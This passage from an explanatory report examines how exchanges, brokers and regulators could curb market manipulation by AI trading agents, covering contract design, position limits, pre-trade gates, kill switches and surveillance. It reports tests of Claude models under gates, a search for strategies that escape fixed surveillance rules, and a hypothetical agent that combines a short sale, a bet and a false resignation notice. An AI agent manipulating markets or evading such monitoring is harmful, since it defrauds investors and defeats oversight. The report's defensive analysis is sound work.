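A good argument for broad markets is that the people who can influence an event often know the most about it. Hanson's market on a project deadline would be little use without the employees who work on the project, and any of them might be able to delay it. Macey and Enriques themselves argue that a prediction market's main product is the information in its prices, so losing well-informed traders makes the market less useful. Turk and colleagues, whom they cite, would instead treat fixing an outcome as a violation in itself and punish it aggressively afterwards.

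Exchanges listed more than 8,000 event contracts in May 2026, or about 260 a day, which is too many to examine each one carefully. Contracts that American exchanges refuse may also reappear on foreign ones.

But a recent case shows how little punishment may deter. In July the CFTC found that George Santos, a former congressman, had traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address while posting misleading statements about his plans. He had to give up about $17,570 and pay a $17,500 penalty, and the CFTC banned him from trading for three years. Leaving the ban aside, these payments would deter only someone who thought the chance of getting caught was at least 50%. A contract on one man's attendance has little forecasting value, so an exchange loses almost nothing by refusing it. Refusing a contract on a chief executive's resignation is harder to justify, because investors would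 like to forecast that.

Sometimes an exchange can prevent manipulation just by writing a better contract. Polymarket's contract on the temperature in Paris depended on a single sensor, which is easier to tamper with than the weather itself. Suppose the exchange had used the median of five stations. If four of them read 17.9, 18.0, 18.1 and 18.2°C and somebody heats the fifth to 22.3°C, the median is still 18.1°C. To push it above 21°C, that person would have to tamper with three stations. An agent that got into the weather service's computers might change all five readings at once, so the readings should not all come from one database.

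### Shrinking or reversing the reward

A position limit reduces what a trader can gain from successful manipulation. Hanson's version required knowing the trader's other interests, but a public exchange has to set the limit without that knowledge.

The limit's effect depends on what it counts. The second Paris bet cost only $119, so a $1,000 cap on the amount staked would not have affected it. But that $119 bought about 21,500 contracts that paid $1 each, so a cap of 1,000 contracts would have cut the profit from $21,398 to just under $1,000. An operator with many accounts could get around the cap unless the exchange linked those accounts.

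A market's designer can also make harmful outcomes unprofitable, which Shi, Conitzer and Guo studied in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (2009). Suppose a company asks an employee for the probability p that a project will finish on time, and pays

$100 × (1 − (x − p)²)

where x is 1 if the project is on time and 0 if it is late. An employee who cannot affect the project earns the most on average by reporting an honest probability. But one who reports 20% and can cause a delay gains $60 by doing so. A fixed bonus of $100 for finishing on time removes this incentive.

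| Employee who reports 20% | Project on time | Project late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment for accuracy | $36 | $96 |
| Payment for accuracy plus bonus | $136 | $96 |

An honest forecast still pays best, because the bonus does not depend on the forecast. The bonus is also large enough to offset any employee's gain from a delay, which is at most $100 under the original rule.

The drawback is that the cost of this kind of protection can grow in proportion to the number of participants, as Shi and colleagues proved. If 1,000 forecasters could each cause a delay, the company might have to pay $100,000 in bonuses. On a public exchange, traders pay one another, so nobody would fund the bonuses.

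The idea may suit AI forecasters better than people, because a developer who trains one by reinforcement learning can add the bonus to its score without spending money. This would help a developer who wants a harmless forecaster, but an exchange could not easily check how a customer's agent was trained.

### What brokers and trading firms must check

An agent's order usually goes through a pre-trade gate, an automatic check that can reject the order before it reaches the market. Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), and it can check every order those accounts send.

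The SEC's Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to run such gates. The gates must block orders that would exceed a customer's credit limit or whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker generally has to control the gates itself rather than leave them to the customer. In its first case under the rule, the SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million over the firm's 2012 software failure.

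The rule is better suited to stopping accidents than manipulation. A spoofer can place orders that are affordable, sensibly priced and of ordinary size. The rule does not specifically require a cap on a trader's total waiting orders or on how often the trader cancels.

The EU's rules for firms that trade by algorithm, known as RTS 6, cover more of the problem. A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market and make sure it does not behave in unintended ways. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unfilled orders, and it must monitor its trading for manipulation with an automated system that can replay past orders.

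Mizuta's results suggest that these tests are useful only if the simulated market reacts to the agent's orders. RTS 6 applies to investment firms, so it doesn't cover a customer who rewrites an agent's instructions at home.

In 2026, regulators asked for fairly general safeguards on AI agents. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee called for safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority, according to Business Quarter. Firms will also need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority. The international Financial Stability Board's 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, to which the Bank contributed, include testing and incident management.

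Few firms have given agents broad autonomy so far. In a British survey published in October, only 2% of the financial firms that responded had done so, while 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, not just trading. Wang and Saxena cite another survey in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

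### Limits outside the model

A limit is much weaker if the agent has to enforce it on itself. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for language-model trading agents in September 2026. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. Seven teams had released their code, and none of that code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model.

The missing limits are less alarming because none of the seven releases could execute orders, and a broker might supply such limits. But builders copy published designs, and the most popular one has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

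The researchers then tested what could happen without these limits. Three language models each sold an entire holding after reading one fake headline, and again after reading the false Emulex press release from 2000. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved this way, the headline caused a crash in every run. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model prevented the crashes.

Such limits could therefore make false news less profitable by stopping other people's agents from overreacting to it. The simulation probably exaggerates the danger, though, because all 400 agents sold everything within one decision cycle, whereas real traders have different models, instructions and holdings.

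### Testing gates on two Claude models

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured how gates affect agents that have honest tasks. The results reported in November cover 1,680 simulated sessions with two Anthropic models, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model saw the order book and its own orders and decided what to do. Its task was either to buy a fixed quantity cheaply or to act as a market maker.

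In some sessions, a gate capped the size of each order, the total quantity the agent had waiting on each side of the market, and the number of price levels it could use. The gate also rejected any order that would trade with another of the agent's own. Some prompts included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct. Surveillance rules then checked the orders for signs of spoofing and for trades between the agent's own orders.

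Every alert was for a self-trade in a market-making session. Haiku, without a gate, had alerts in 3 of 240 such sessions, and Sonnet had more.

| Sonnet as a market maker | Sessions with an alert | Average quantity both bought and sold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No gate or reminder | 10 of 30 | 22.9 lots |
| Reminder only | 2 of 30 | 20.4 lots |
| Gate only | 0 of 30 | 18.1 lots |
| Gate and reminder | 0 of 30 | 18.7 lots |

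These trades resemble wash trades, but Sonnet probably made them by accident when it placed a new order without cancelling an old one on the other side.

The gate was bound to remove the alerts, because it rejected exactly the orders that would have caused them. A broker who installs a gate therefore learns nothing about what the agent tried to do from the absence of alerts, and can learn more from the orders the gate rejected.

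The gate also reduced the quantity that Sonnet both bought and sold by about 15%. Of the 89 orders it rejected, 63 broke the limit on price levels, 16 would have traded with Sonnet's own orders, and 9 exceeded the cap on total quantity. A broker could prevent self-trades while rejecting fewer other orders by keeping only the self-trade check, but it would lose the checks that might stop a spoofer. If 2,000 shares usually wait at the best price, a cap of twice that quantity would reject the 20,000-share fake order in the earlier example.

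The reminder made Sonnet's alerts less common without clearly reducing its trading. It cut Haiku's trading by 2.8 lots with no detectable benefit, so operators should test a reminder on their own model instead of assuming it helps.

In further tests with simple scripted traders, the gate also blocked new orders from any account that had cancelled more than 90% of its recent orders. This cut a large, honest market maker's volume by about 9%. The loss could be far larger on a real exchange, where high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, according to Coscia's argument at his appeal.

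Neither model triggered a spoofing alert. When the researchers asked Sonnet to devise a strategy that would escape surveillance, it refused in all 240 rounds. The evidence is encouraging but narrow, because it covers only one company's models. An agent that learns only from profit, as Byrd's did, has not been trained to refuse.

### Stopping the whole market

Exchanges can also pause trading for everyone. In the United States, trading in a large company's shares pauses if the price stays at a limit, usually 5% from its recent average, for 15 seconds. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, this pause never started in 300 runs with a fake headline, perhaps because the price moved too quickly.

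A trading pause gives people time to check a false story, but it doesn't prevent ordinary spoofing, which may move a price by only a few cents.

The Bank of England is considering stronger measures. In her June speech, Breeden asked "whether the system can also observe and contain" the behaviour of AI agents (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November the Financial Policy Committee said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control autonomous agents (Bank of England, 2026, *Financial Policy Committee Record*).

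The Bank is also running simulations. It rejected a parliamentary committee's view that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach in a letter described in Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In June it joined Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, in a project to observe language models managing portfolios in a simulated market, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). The researchers aim to find out what makes the agents act alike and to explore ways of changing their behaviour.

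To use a kill switch on AI traders alone, an exchange would have to know which orders come from them, and many orders carry no agent identifier. Without identifiers, the exchange would have to stop all traders. Even a switch that stopped only AI traders could do harm if it removed many market makers while prices were falling, leaving few buyers.

### Surveillance after the trade

Surveillance can stop an agent's scheme partway through, although it cannot reject an order. That would help a lot against 200 small attempts spread over several weeks. It would not have helped the investors who sold to Larch's agent, because that trade was over within minutes.

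False alarms are the main drawback of detection. Suppose a broker has 150,000 agent accounts, of which 150 manipulate the market. A detector that catches 95% of the manipulators and flags 1% of the honest accounts would flag about 143 manipulators and 1,500 honest accounts. Fewer than one alert in ten would be correct, so the broker could not simply close every flagged account.

Nandi and colleagues found the same trade-off. They used a computer search to find strategies that escaped their fixed surveillance rules. A detector trained on examples caught all of these strategies, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, honest market maker.

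Evidence from real prediction markets also suggests that an alert is only a starting point for an investigation. Macey and Enriques describe a study by Mitts and Ofir, who screened two years of trading on Polymarket for signs of inside information. The screen flagged about 211,000 combinations of a trader and a market. Where the market had settled, the flagged traders were on the winning side 75.0% of the time, compared with the 74.4% implied by the prices they paid, so as a group they were barely better informed than the market. Traders with the highest suspicion scores did much better than their prices implied, but some of them may just have been skilful.

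The CFTC announced in August 2025 that it would adopt Nasdaq's surveillance software, which produces automated alerts and can compare activity across markets. More alerts will help only if the agency has enough people to investigate them.

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, would automate more of the work. They propose four layers of oversight, some of which would use AI agents:

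1. Software beside each trading model checks its behaviour and can cut it off within milliseconds.
2. The firm combines information from all its models. It might notice several agents spoofing together even if each one looks innocent.
3. Regulators' own agents compare anonymised data from many firms, looking for collusion or other patterns that no single firm could see.
4. Independent auditors check the controls.

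Kurshan and colleagues illustrate their proposal with spoofing, which detectors like Byrd's would look for at several levels. They did not build or test the whole system. Copies of one detector at several levels would all miss the same kinds of spoofing. The proposal partly addresses this by recommending varied designs from different suppliers. Regulators would still need firms to continuously share data about their models, which many firms would presumably resist.

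### What a single venue cannot see

| Measure | Spoofing | Real trades that push a price | False information | Outcome manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing a contract | No effect | Helps if the contract settles on a price that is easy to push | Removes one way to profit | Prevents it for that contract |
| Position limit | Little effect | Reduces the gain | Reduces the gain | Reduces the gain |
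| Pre-trade gate | Stops large fake orders | Stops very large orders and trades with oneself | Can limit victims' losses | No effect |
| Trading halt | Usually no effect | Stops large, sustained moves | Gives people time to check | No effect |
| Surveillance | Can find the pattern | Can find it if the data cover both markets | Shows only the trades | Shows only the trades |

Gates and surveillance work best against spoofing because all the evidence is in one order book. Real trades can look innocent to an exchange that sees only half of them. According to SEBI, someone who examined only Jane Street's share trades would have seen a trader with poor results.

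Manipulation that involves conduct outside the market is harder still to prevent. Suppose an agent shorts a company's shares through a broker, buys prediction market contracts that pay out if the company's chief executive leaves, and posts a false resignation notice on a website. The broker sees only a small short sale, the prediction market only a small bet, and the website's operator only an anonymous post, so none of them has a good reason to intervene. The SEC's order database could reveal the short sale but not the bet or the post.

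The company that runs the agent's model may be the only one able to see all three before the price moves. The trading rules described above do not require it to compare an agent's posts with its orders. If the operator runs a downloaded model at home, no company sees the whole scheme, and investigators have to reconstruct it from separate records after the money has moved.
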